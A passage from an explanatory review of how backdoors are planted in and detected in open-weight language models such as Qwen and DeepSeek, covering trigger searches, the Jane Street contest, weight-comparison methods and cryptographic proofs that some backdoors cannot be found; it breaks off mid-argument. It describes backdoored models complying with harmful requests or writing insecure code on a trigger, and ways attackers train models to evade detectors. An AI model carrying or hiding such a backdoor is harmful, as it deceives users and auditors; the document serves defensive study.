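Jailbreaks also interfered with the simple search, especially with Qwen3-4B. When the model's task was to label messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but that meant very little because 97% of the random tokens made the model label harmful messages as safe. When the task was to refuse harmful requests, 344 other candidates did better than the trigger. Hughes and colleagues argue that a model this easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. That may be true of a model that normally resists jailbreaks, but it doesn't help with models like R1, which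 was easy to jailbreak from the start.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers also measured how the weights respond to each candidate. Filtering on this measurement removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the triggers. But the paper gives the cut-off as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so the method still needs a test with a cut-off fixed in advance.

The backdoor most like the invoice model has no special trigger word. The model is meant to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he comes up, and normally about everyone else. Depending on the base model, the attack succeeded in 55% to 100% of the responses that discussed him (63% for Qwen3-4B). The researchers consider it the stealthiest attack in their benchmark, because a tester who doesn't suspect the target has no reason to look for it. But some triggers spread to related subjects. A backdoor trained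 on phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time, so a tester who tried any recent president would have found it.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain developed a method that needs neither the weights nor a list of candidate triggers. They ask the model an ordinary question, such as how to make coffee, then send its answer back as the next prompt, and repeat this up to ten times. The model has no memory of the earlier steps. They expect its text to drift towards its fine-tuning data and eventually include a trigger.

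They tested this "self-feeding" on six models with 3 billion to 15 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, using 20 starting questions for each. It found the backdoor in five of the six. Only 23 of the 120 chains (19%) reached a trigger, but a tester needs only one. Asking the same question ten times worked for just one of the 120 combinations of question and model. Self-feeding also raised two false alarms, so 92% of its alarms were correct.

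The chance that a chain succeeds probably varies a lot between models. In one case, 20 attempts never revealed the model's backdoor. If every chain had an independent 19% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be 99%, by the formula from the last section. More questions won't help much with a model whose answers don't drift towards its trigger.

These backdoors were unusually easy to find. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,600 were malicious, and training made ten passes over the data. The triggers were requests like "show my login credentials", and the response was the name of an attack, which the detector could find with a keyword search. The 20 starting questions were supposed to be unrelated to the triggers, but one was "I lost my credentials can you help". A backdoor trained with a few dozen poisoned examples and a subtler response would be much harder to catch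 this way.

### The Jane Street puzzle

Public contests are a better test in one respect, because the searchers didn't plant the backdoor. In February 2026 Jane Street, a New York trading firm, challenged the public to find hidden triggers in four models. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that the small warm-up model was based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the other three, with 671 billion parameters each, on DeepSeek-V3. Contestants could download the weights or question the models through a service that also showed the models' internal activity. Jane Street apparently spent 20,000 GPU hours training the backdoors, according to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*.

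Few contestants found the triggers in Jane Street's dormant LLM challenge. There were about 100 entrants, according to *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026). About 15 solved the warm-up, three fully solved the first large model, and nobody solved the other two, according to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, which summarises Jane Street's results.

The trigger for the warm-up was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model spell out the golden ratio (about 1.618) in English. This backdoor was also fuzzy and often responded to any mention of pi. The trigger for the first large model was a starting position in the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid live or die according to fixed rules. If a user typed in a grid of dots and letter Os, the model worked out the next position. No list of likely phrases would have included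 such a grid. The response was also harmless, so a method like ToxScreen's, which ranks candidates by a known bad behaviour, would have had no such behaviour to measure.

The wrong answers are also informative. In March, after six weeks of work and more than 5,000 recorded tests, Kruger posted what he thought was a complete solution. He believed, for example, that the first large model's trigger was the system prompt "Current date: October 2025". The model normally refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but it complied when given this prompt and refused when he changed the month or the year. On 12 May, when Jane Street announced the results, he wrote that he had been wrong about all three large models. He now thinks they were just following the system prompt. He had found many dots and letter Os when analyzing the weights, but had discarded them as noise.

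*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes behavior that looked even more like a planted backdoor but wasn't the intended one. When asked for a login function, the first large model normally compared hashed passwords, which is safer than storing them as plain text. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025." it switched to plain text. "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34." had the same effect, while "bananas" and "Current year: 2026." didn't.

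Someone who had tested only the years 2025 and 2026 might have reported a sleeper agent. CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's tests of insecure code have the same problem, since a few irrelevant words can evidently change how safely a DeepSeek model writes code. Jane Street had altered this model, so the official DeepSeek-V3 may be more stable. A repeatable change is good evidence that a model is sensitive to a phrase, but not that anyone planted the phrase as a trigger.

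Running the models wasn't the most productive approach in the contest. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes getting nowhere by prompting the models and examining their internal activity, and making progress only after turning to the weights. At least one of the three winning approaches to the first large model also compared that model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3.

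ArianVR began a smaller contest in July 2026. *Backdoor Challenge Announcement* offered $51,200 to anyone who could find a backdoor hidden in one of seven models based on SmolLM2, which has only 135 million parameters. ArianVR claims that every open-source scanner they tried found no backdoor in any of the seven, and that several rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The announcement doesn't name the scanners, and ArianVR has a reason to make the contest sound hard, but the claim fits how badly BAIT and ICLScan did on other people's models.

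### Searches of official releases

None of these studies aimed to find a backdoor in an official DeepSeek or Qwen release. The closest they came was Hasan and Hossain's test of the original Qwen3-8B, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They used it as an example of a clean model, so they would have counted any alarm from self-feeding as false. Jane Street's contestants searched much larger models, but those were copies that everyone knew had backdoors.

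Scanning an official release would also be harder than the tests suggest. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is more than 100 times as large as any model in Microsoft's test. The bigger problem is probably the training data. Microsoft had just trained its "I HATE YOU" models on about 2,600 examples, half of them with the same trigger, so it isn't surprising that the trigger dominated the text they reproduced. A developer who planted a backdoor during the original training could mix a few hundred poisoned examples into millions of ordinary ones. The model would then have far more text to reproduce. The scanner examines only the largest group of recurring fragments, which would probably come from something other than the poisoned examples.

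## Finding a backdoor by reading or comparing weights

Someone who has a model's files can also look for a backdoor in the weights themselves, without guessing a prompt that sets it off. This is much easier for a reupload than for an official release. A suspicious fine-tune of Qwen has an obvious reference copy, Alibaba's own checkpoint. Subtracting the official weights removes everything the two models have in common and leaves only what the fine-tune's maker changed. (If the page doesn't name the base model, lineage tests can often identify it.)

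Auditors have no trusted version of an official checkpoint to compare it with, and the closest substitute is an earlier release by the same developer. An auditor could compare DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, for example, but would miss any backdoor that DeepSeek had put into both. The comparison would also be hard to interpret, because developers change a lot between releases and a backdoor might account for very little of the difference.

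### Turning a difference into words

The difference between two models' weights consists of billions of small numbers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several ways of interpreting them, the most successful of which does not require running the suspect model.

While a language model processes a token, it keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. After the last layer, the model compares this list with a stored list for each token in its vocabulary, and a better match makes that token more likely to come next. The method looks at the matrices through which each layer adds to the residual stream:

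1. Subtract the base model's version of each matrix from the suspect's, which gives $\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$.
2. Split the difference into separate patterns, ordered by size: $\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^\top + \dots$ Here $v_i$ is the activity inside the layer that sets off a change, $u_i$ is what the layer then adds to the residual stream, and $\sigma_i$ is how strongly it does so. Keep the four largest patterns.
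3. Translate each $u_i$ into words by checking which tokens it matches best.

Suppose the residual stream has two numbers. One unit in the base model adds (1, 2) to it, the same unit in the suspect adds (2.8, 4.4), and nothing else differs. The difference is (1.8, 2.4), so $\sigma$ = 3 and $u$ = (0.6, 0.8). If the stored list is (0.6, 0.8) for "whale" and (0.8, −0.6) for "table", then $u$ has a match of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1 with "whale" and 0 with "table", and the auditor learns that the fine-tune taught the model something about whales.

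In a real model, later layers transform whatever an earlier layer adds, so a direct match can mislead. Petrowitsch and colleagues correct for this with the J++-lens, which estimates the effect of the later layers from the base model's behaviour on ordinary text. The correction improved the results in all 12 of their tests.

They also tried two methods that require running the suspect model. One subtracts the two models' internal activity on ordinary text, and the other lists the tokens that the suspect model is more likely to produce than the base model. Both work only if the backdoor leaves some trace when the trigger is absent.

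### Five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B

The team planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small Qwen model. A code word triggers three of them, which make the model write "I hate you", bring up whales and comply with harmful requests, respectively. The subject of the prompt triggers the other two. One makes the model bring up whales when the prompt is about classical music, and the other makes it criticise Elon Musk when the prompt is about him. The team trained the harmful-request backdoor twice, once by adjusting all the weights and once with an adapter, making six models in total. It then trained a second version of each model to keep words associated with the hidden behaviour out of its ordinary answers.

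For each model, the team chose words that name the behaviour, such as "whale", and recorded the highest rank any of them reached among 72,558 words.

| Backdoor | Weights, first version | Weights, second version | Activity, first version | Activity, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 3 | 267 | 8,387 |
| Whales, code word | 1 | 1 | 131 | 13,983 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 3 | 61 | 2,012 |
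| Harmful requests, all weights | 7 | 4 | 1,540 | 1,353 |
| Harmful requests, adapter | 1 | 3 | 6,568 | 3,527 |
| Criticism of Musk | 20 | 1 | 2,209 | 2,864 |

Comparing weights put a relevant word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models. Comparing outputs did just as well on some of the first versions, ranking a whale word first for both whale backdoors and "hate" second for the "I hate you" model. But in the second version of the "I hate you" model, "hate" fell to 789th.

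The weight comparison can also miss backdoors. When Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled the units inside the layers of the code-word whale model, which doesn't affect how the model works, the best whale word fell from first to 101st. When they put the backdoor only into matrices that the method doesn't examine, the best whale word fell to 261st. The other two methods still worked in both cases, so they advise auditors to use both kinds of method.

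However, shuffling a model's units does not hide tampering well. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves the units in place, so a large difference in every direction is itself a sign of tampering. An auditor could probably also undo the shuffling with the pairing step from Zhu and colleagues' lineage test.

A high rank doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. For each backdoored model, the team trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The telltale words ranked low, as expected, in the controls for most of the backdoors. For the harmful-request adapter, the telltale words were those of a refusal, and they ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that the training involved refusals, but it had not shown that a code word switched them off. Similarly, "whale" would probably rank at the top for a model fine-tuned for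 a whale museum without a backdoor.

The invoice model from earlier would be harder to catch than any of these. Its list might well contain "payment" and "account", but so would the list for an invoice model without a backdoor. The substituted account number wouldn't appear, because the team removed digits from its rankings.

Poisoned examples also made up an unusually large share of the training data in this study, from 20% to 50%. If only one example in a thousand were poisoned, the largest patterns in the difference would mostly reflect the legitimate training. Petrowitsch and colleagues haven't tested how quickly their results get worse as that share falls. They also knew what the backdoor was when they chose the telltale words. A real auditor, without that knowledge, would have to read the lists and notice something odd.

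### Reading the trigger from the weights

The words in these lists mostly describe what a backdoor does. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) looks for the trigger instead, also without running the suspect model. Besides the suspect checkpoint, the method needs the trusted base model and about five harmless fine-tunes of it.

Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities and to correct users who suggested the wrong one. In the backdoored copies, a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" at the start of the prompt makes the model agree with the user's mistake. If a fine-tune has taught a model to watch for "ledger", the matrices that read incoming tokens should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens. For a token $k$, the method therefore computes

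$\sigma(k)$ = average of $\lVert \Delta W\, x(k) \rVert$ over the matrices at one place in the network

where $x(k)$ is what the base model feeds into those matrices when it reads token $k$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of the resulting list of numbers.

By itself this score is nearly useless, because some tokens score high in every fine-tune of the same base. Even two unrelated harmless fine-tunes had scores with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each token's score is for that token:

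$z(k) = \dfrac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$

Here $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score when the method compares harmless fine-tunes with each other. For example, using made-up numbers, if "the" scores 5.0 in the suspect, with a mean of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its $z$ is 0.5. If "ledger" scores 2.0, with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its $z$ is 12.

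The method scores each token by its highest $z$ at any of the places it examines in the early layers, then picks the token with the highest score, ignoring punctuation and short fragments. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar chose this statistic before creating the triggers for the main test. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14 models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because they learned the task poorly. The training data included similar phrases without a backdoor, such as "Quartz tally:", so the method couldn't succeed just by detecting an unusual opening. But the 14 models share only six triggers, so they are weaker evidence than 14 unrelated backdoors would be.

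Khilar trained eight models to resist the rule by penalizing high scores on the statistic, and the method did not identify the trigger in any of them. The backdoor still worked every time, and the models were as accurate as before on ordinary questions.

Even with the penalty, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network in all eight models, but another token scored higher elsewhere. An auditor could catch such cases by checking the top token from each place, about ten in all. Khilar hasn't measured how many false leads this would produce for harmless models, and an attacker who expected this check could train against it too.

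The method finds a trace of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar reset all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. Further harmless fine-tuning left the success rate at 99% in an earlier set of models. Deleting the recovered word from users' prompts, however, cut the average success rate from 100% to 5% across six triggers.

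Petrowitsch and colleagues tried a related way of finding triggers on their larger Qwen models. The method ranked a trigger word first or second for the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk backdoors, but much lower for the other two. For the first three, the triggers also ranked high in the control models, because the controls had been trained on the same prompts. A word found this way is therefore only a lead, which the auditor has to test by running the model. The method still gave better leads than the team's version of the first step of Microsoft's scanner, in which the model reproduces its training data. That step ranked no trigger word above 2,950th.

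### A reference from another developer

If an official release has no trusted earlier version, an auditor can compare it with a different developer's model. Subtracting the weights makes no sense when the architectures differ, so *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, from researchers at Anthropic and the Montreal institute Mila, compares the models' internal activity instead. The researchers ran pairs of models on the same web pages and chats, about 100 million tokens in total, and trained a program to break that activity into recurring patterns called features. They reserved some features for each model alone, to capture whatever the other lacked.

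The researchers compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Besides the broad feature for agreement with the Chinese government, they found narrower features in Qwen for Taiwan, Hong Kong and criticism of Chinese lending abroad. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. They also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a small distilled DeepSeek model and found a feature in the OpenAI model that controls its refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. They hadn't known to look for this feature, so the method can find differences nobody suspected.

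The DeepSeek model also had a feature for agreement with the Chinese government, which the researchers present as replicating the Qwen result. But the model's full name, Deepseek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, indicates that DeepSeek built it on Qwen3-8B. It may have inherited the feature from Qwen, so the finding isn't independent evidence about how DeepSeek trains its own models.

None of this is evidence of a backdoor, and the researchers don't say whether developers deliberately trained any of these features into the models. Most of the features that appeared in only one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The method can find only features that the sample text activates. If "Halden Freight" doesn't occur in the 100 million tokens, the invoice model's backdoor will probably stay inactive and the method will find no feature for it.

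### Judging a checkpoint on its own

An auditor with no reference copy can look for statistical patterns common to backdoored weights, usually by training a classifier on many models known to be clean or backdoored. In *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), such a classifier perfectly separated clean from backdoored adapters for three families of base models. Adapters are easier to check than full models because an adapter file contains only the changes to the base model. The classifier also needs examples of the attack. According to Khilar, this one used 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model.

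Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) also report, in *Lazare, veni foras*, that a detector written by an AI agent, using no reference copy, flagged 91.4% of their backdoored test checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. By the formula for clean results, a pass from this detector multiplies the odds of such a backdoor by 0.086/0.903, or about a tenth. That is useful evidence, but only about the one kind of backdoor tested. If a hub ran the detector on all 151,448 Qwen derivatives and nearly all were harmless, it would wrongly flag more than 14,000 of them. Zeng and colleagues advise users to treat audits as evidence rather than guarantees.

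### Larger models

DeepSeek's V4-Pro is about 400 times as large as the model in Petrowitsch and colleagues' tests and more than 4,000 times as large as SmolLM2-360M. Evidence from smaller increases in size is discouraging for methods that look for statistical signs of a backdoor in the weights. According to Khilar, one such method detected backdoored adapters perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that none of 19 weight statistics had an area under the curve above 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. When set to raise no false alarms on the four clean adapters, the best statistic caught 9 of 19 poisoned ones. The random starting point of training affected the weights more than the amount of poison did. However, a test of the models' behaviour still worked at the larger size with the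 same thresholds.

Older studies suggest why backdoors are harder to find in the weights of larger models. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked for a sign of backdoors known from image models and didn't find it in much larger code models, perhaps because the change was spread over more weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) had more success with simpler language models on its hardest task, which fits the idea that a model with spare capacity can learn a trigger with little detectable change to its weights. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, from a US intelligence research programme, concluded, as Khilar quotes it, that weight analysis "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

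Comparing a model with its base might work better, since subtracting the base's weights removes everything that training didn't change. This helped with at least one of the large models in Jane Street's contest, though the contestants knew there was a backdoor to find. Khilar's method would also be expensive for models that large, because an auditor who couldn't find five trustworthy fine-tunes would have to train them. The results apply more directly to fine-tunes of Qwen's small models, which are about the same size as the models in these tests.

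### Quantised copies

Many users run a quantised copy, whose rounded weights are harder to compare with the original. In Khilar's tests, a harmless fine-tune changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. If a 4-bit format rounded weights to the nearest 0.01 and a typical weight were about 0.03 (both made-up figures), the typical rounding error would be 0.01/√12, or about 0.003. That is 10% of the weight and roughly 100 times the change from fine-tuning. A large change to a few weights might still stand out, but a subtle one would be very hard to detect.

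If a GGUF file is supposed to be a plain conversion of an official model, an auditor can avoid this problem by repeating the conversion with the same software and settings. If the two files match exactly, nobody has altered the weights. A mismatch proves little, because the maker may have used another version of the software or settings not listed on the page. To do the same for a quantised fine-tune, the auditor would first need the full-precision version from its maker.

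Rounding can also change what a model does. To simplify, suppose a harmful behaviour switches on when a certain number in the model reaches 0.05, and the number in the full-precision version is 0.046. Tests of that version will never show the behaviour, but rounding to the nearest hundredth turns the number into 0.05 and switches it on. This could happen by accident, or an attacker could choose the weights so that only the compressed copies misbehave. Rounding could also weaken a backdoor that works in the original.

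A clean result for the full-precision model is only indirect evidence about its quantised copies, even if their makers converted it honestly. Behavioural tests are more informative when run on the exact file the user plans to use. For example, a company that uses a 4-bit version of Qwen should test that version, and test again if it switches to a different compression.

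## Proofs that some planted backdoors cannot be found

The detection methods described so far all have blind spots, and better methods might remove some of them. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors. The proofs assume that some mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Nobody has proved this, but modern cryptography relies on similar assumptions.

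### An untrusted trainer and an inspector

The paper's main example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The bank tests the model on past applications it kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants. The bank won't discover this from its test unless one of the applications it kept back happens to contain the right changes.

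Formally, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. One trains a model $\tilde h$ and produces a secret key. The other takes an input $x$ and uses the key to find a similar input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer. If the model answers 1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject", then $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. This backdoor is more powerful than the one in the invoice model, which works for only one supplier.

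A backdoored model is undetectable only by comparison with what an honest trainer would have produced. The definition therefore has an honest training algorithm, which produces $h$, and a malicious one, which produces $\tilde h$. An inspector gets a model from one of them and has to decide whether to flag it. The inspector can be any algorithm, including one that nobody has invented yet. Its advantage is

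advantage = |chance of flagging a backdoored model − chance of flagging an honest model|

An inspector that flags 60% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.1, while one that decides by coin toss has an advantage of 0.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient inspector has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number $n$ that measures the size of the secret, such as the length of the key in bits. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. An advantage is negligible if, for every fixed power of $n$, it eventually stays below 1 divided by that power. For example, $1/2^n$ is negligible. It stays below $1/n^{10}$ once $n$ reaches 59, and at $n$ = 128 it is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. These definitions describe what happens as $n$ grows, so they don't determine how long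 an attacker's key would have to be in practice.

The advantage also determines what a clean result is worth. An inspector with a false-positive rate of $\alpha$ and an advantage of $\delta$ has a false-negative rate of $1-\alpha-\delta$. By the formula for clean results, a pass therefore multiplies the odds of a backdoor by

$\dfrac{1-\alpha-\delta}{1-\alpha} = 1-\dfrac{\delta}{1-\alpha}$

If $\delta$ is negligible and the inspector doesn't flag nearly every honest model, this is effectively 1, so a pass is no evidence against this kind of backdoor.

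### Query access and full access

Goldwasser and colleagues define two main versions of undetectability, which differ in what the inspector can see. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it escapes every efficient inspector that can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. In symbols, for every efficient inspector $A$,

$\left|\Pr[A^{\tilde h}=1]-\Pr[A^{h}=1]\right|$ is negligible,

where $A^{h}$ means that $A$ can query $h$ but not look inside it, and an output of 1 means that it flags the model.

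A backdoor is white-box undetectable if the same holds for inspectors that have the complete model:

$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\right|$ is negligible.

In the white-box setting, the inspector has the architecture, every weight and the training data, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out. White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee than black-box undetectability, because an inspector with the weights can run any query and do much more.

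CrowdStrike's and Booz Allen's tests were black-box in this sense, since they examined only the models' outputs. Microsoft's scanner uses the model's internal attention, and Khilar's method examines the weights, so a proof about black-box inspectors doesn't cover either.

### A backdoor that responds only to a signature

By the black-box theorem, if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that is black-box undetectable. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes, as in RSA, appears to be one.

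A backdoor triggered by an ordinary password would escape an inspector that can only query the model. A random phrase of eight tokens from DeepSeek-V3's vocabulary has more possible values than a 128-bit key, so nobody could try them all. But someone who found the password in the model could use it on any input. The backdoor in the theorem avoids this by using digital signatures, the same tool publishers use to sign model files.

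The trainer keeps the private signing key and puts only the public key in the model, along with machinery that checks whether each input carries a valid signature. The model gives the answer the attacker wants when the signature is valid, and otherwise answers exactly as a model without the backdoor would.

In the toy version of RSA from earlier, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3. Suppose the details of a loan application have the hash 4. If the applicant encodes the signature 16 in the last digits of some entries, the model computes 16³ mod 33, gets 4, and approves the loan because the result matches the hash. With 5 instead of 16, the calculation gives 26, and the model evaluates the application as usual. An applicant could try all 33 possible signatures here, but real signature schemes have far too many to try.

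The proof shows that an inspector who could detect the backdoor could also forge signatures. Suppose an inspector could tell the backdoored model from the honest one with an advantage of 1% after sending a million queries. The two models give identical answers to every query without a valid signature, so in at least 1% of cases, one of the million queries must contain a valid signature. Anyone could turn this inspector into a forger by checking each of its queries with the public key and keeping the one that passes. In a secure signature scheme, no efficient algorithm can forge a signature with more than negligible probability, so no such inspector exists.

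The backdoored model is therefore practically as accurate as the original, and a larger set of test applications won't help the bank find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also call the backdoor non-replicable, because the signature depends on the rest of the application, so someone who buys one altered application can't use it to produce another. Even an investigator who recovered hundreds of fraudulent applications couldn't use them to make a new one, though resubmitting an old one would still set off the backdoor.

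### What an inspector of the weights might notice

An inspector who opens the network might still see the added parts. They must include the public key, a calculation that checks signatures, and a switch that overrides the normal answer, none of which has an obvious use in a loan model. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide these parts. They show that for some signature schemes the check fits into a network four layers deep, so adding it to a larger model needn't make that model any deeper. They think such a network would look fairly natural, but they don't prove that an inspector would miss the backdoor.

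Even an inspector who has read every weight and found the backdoor can't produce an input that sets it off, because that takes a valid signature and the inspector has only the public key. This could make an accusation harder to prove, since the inspector could point to a suspicious mechanism but couldn't show its effect on a real application. But the bank wouldn't need a demonstration to reject the model.

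### A backdoor hidden in the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who has all the weights, the malicious network has to look like an honest one throughout. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible for a simple kind of model that uses random Fourier features. Such a model has one hidden layer, whose weights the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. Each unit in that layer computes

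$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$

where $g_i$ is a list of random numbers from the normal distribution (the bell curve) and $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The expression $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ means multiplying each number in $g_i$ by the matching number in $x$ and adding up the results. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$, and the model's answer is the sign of $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$.

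The malicious trainer uses the correct training data and follows the training algorithm exactly, but draws the lists $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution. This distribution uses a secret key $s$ and makes every $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ very close to a whole number plus a half, such as 0.5, 1.5 or −2.5. Adding $s$ to an input then shifts the angle in every unit by an odd number of half-turns, which reverses the sign of each cosine. The total therefore changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer, whatever output weights training produced.

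A toy network with two inputs and two hidden units shows the effect. Let both $b_i$ be 0, and let

- $g_1$ = (0.3, 1.2), with output weight 2
- $g_2$ = (−0.7, 1.2), with output weight 1
- $s$ = (1, 1), so that $\langle g_1,s\rangle$ = 1.5 and $\langle g_2,s\rangle$ = 0.5

For the input (0.5, 0.25), the units give cos(2π × 0.45) = −0.95 and cos(2π × −0.05) = 0.95. The total is 2 × (−0.95) + 0.95 = −0.95, a rejection. Adding the key changes the input to (1.5, 1.25). The units now give 0.95 and −0.95, and the total is 0.95, an approval.

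With only two inputs, anyone who plotted enough of the lists $g_i$ as points would see parallel stripes. The stripes become thin layers in a high-dimensional space when there are many inputs, which gave the distribution its nickname, "Gaussian pancakes". The layers are visible only along the secret direction $s$, so an inspector who doesn't know $s$ sees what appear to be ordinary random numbers.

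The theorem also allows a small key, such as one that changes only 100 of a model's million inputs. But the secret is then hidden in only those 100 inputs, which makes it easier to find. This weakness doesn't affect the proof, which concerns what happens as the number of inputs grows. A real attacker would have to choose between a less noticeable change to the input and a key that is harder to find.

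### Why finding it would mean solving a lattice problem

The proof that no efficient inspector can find this backdoor assumes the hardness of a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). The solver gets many pairs $(y,z)$, in which $y$ is a list of numbers from the normal distribution, and has to work out which of two methods produced them:

- $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1, unrelated to $y$
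- $z=\gamma\langle y,u\rangle+e \pmod 1$, where $u$ is a secret direction, $\gamma$ is a known large number and $e$ is a small random error

Here "mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point. For example, if $\gamma\langle y,u\rangle$ is 7.32 and the error is 0.01, the solver receives only 0.33.

The argument is a reduction, which means that it turns a successful inspector into a solver for a problem that researchers believe to be hard. In outline:

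1. Suppose that an efficient inspector can tell backdoored networks from honest ones with more than a negligible advantage.
2. Take a collection of CLWE pairs of unknown origin and keep only those in which $z$ is close to 0.5. If the pairs follow the secret rule, the remaining lists $y$ are Gaussian pancakes. If $z$ is unrelated to $y$, they are ordinary random numbers.
3. Use these lists as the hidden layer of a network and train the output weights in the normal way. This doesn't require knowing the secret. The result is a backdoored network in the first case and an honest network in the second.
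4. Give the network to the inspector. Its verdict now reveals which kind of pairs the collection contained, so it solves CLWE.

An efficient solver for CLWE would in turn lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for two problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to estimate the shortest distance between two grid points, and the other is to find a set of short steps in independent directions. The formal assumption is that no efficient quantum algorithm can solve both. Cryptographers make the same kind of assumption when they design encryption to withstand quantum computers.

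The theorem therefore covers every efficient inspector. Some existing detectors look for directions in which a model's internal data vary unusually. They fail here, as would any future efficient detector, because one that worked would break an important part of modern cryptography.

The bank also can't protect itself by demanding proof that the company ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, because the company did run it on that data. The bank would also need to control the random numbers or get proof that the company drew them honestly.

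Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for networks with one random layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals and leave positive ones unchanged. Its secrecy depends on the difficulty of a different problem, sparse PCA, which requires detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

### Weaknesses of the random-features backdoor

This backdoor is easy to copy because the attacker always adds the same key. An investigator who obtains one application both before and after the change can subtract one from the other to recover the key, then confirm the backdoor by checking that every $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is close to a whole number plus a half. The theorem's guarantee therefore holds only if nobody has caught the backdoor in use.

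The result also requires that, for every input, the model's total before taking the sign not be too close to zero. Otherwise, small errors in the half-turns could keep the answer from reversing. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a technical condition, since attackers can already change such borderline answers with other methods.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) makes a more serious criticism. It argues that someone without the key to Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoor can efficiently outperform the key holder. Many models have natural weak points, where a small change to the input reverses the answer although nobody planted anything. Goldwasser and colleagues argue that a key holder can use a far smaller change than these natural attacks need, but they don't prove that outsiders can't do as well.

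If so, the key holder has no special power over this type of model, because anyone could fool it at least as easily. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but the model's fragility becomes more of a concern than the backdoor itself.

### Obfuscated models

The signature backdoor is hard to copy but may be visible in the weights, while the random-features backdoor is invisible but easy to copy. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a natural training method could allow a backdoor that is both invisible and hard to copy. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues construct one for any training method, provided that honest developers obfuscate their models before releasing them.

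Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. The theorem relies on a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. Under it, if two programs of equal size give the same output for every input, no efficient algorithm can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. For example, one program might double a number by adding it to itself and the other by multiplying it by two.

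The theorem assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist. The proof also uses a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string (a seed) into a longer one that looks random. Suppose that it stretches 128 bits into 256. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings of that length, but the generator can produce at most 2¹²⁸ of them, so a truly random 256-bit string almost certainly has no seed. The argument compares three programs:

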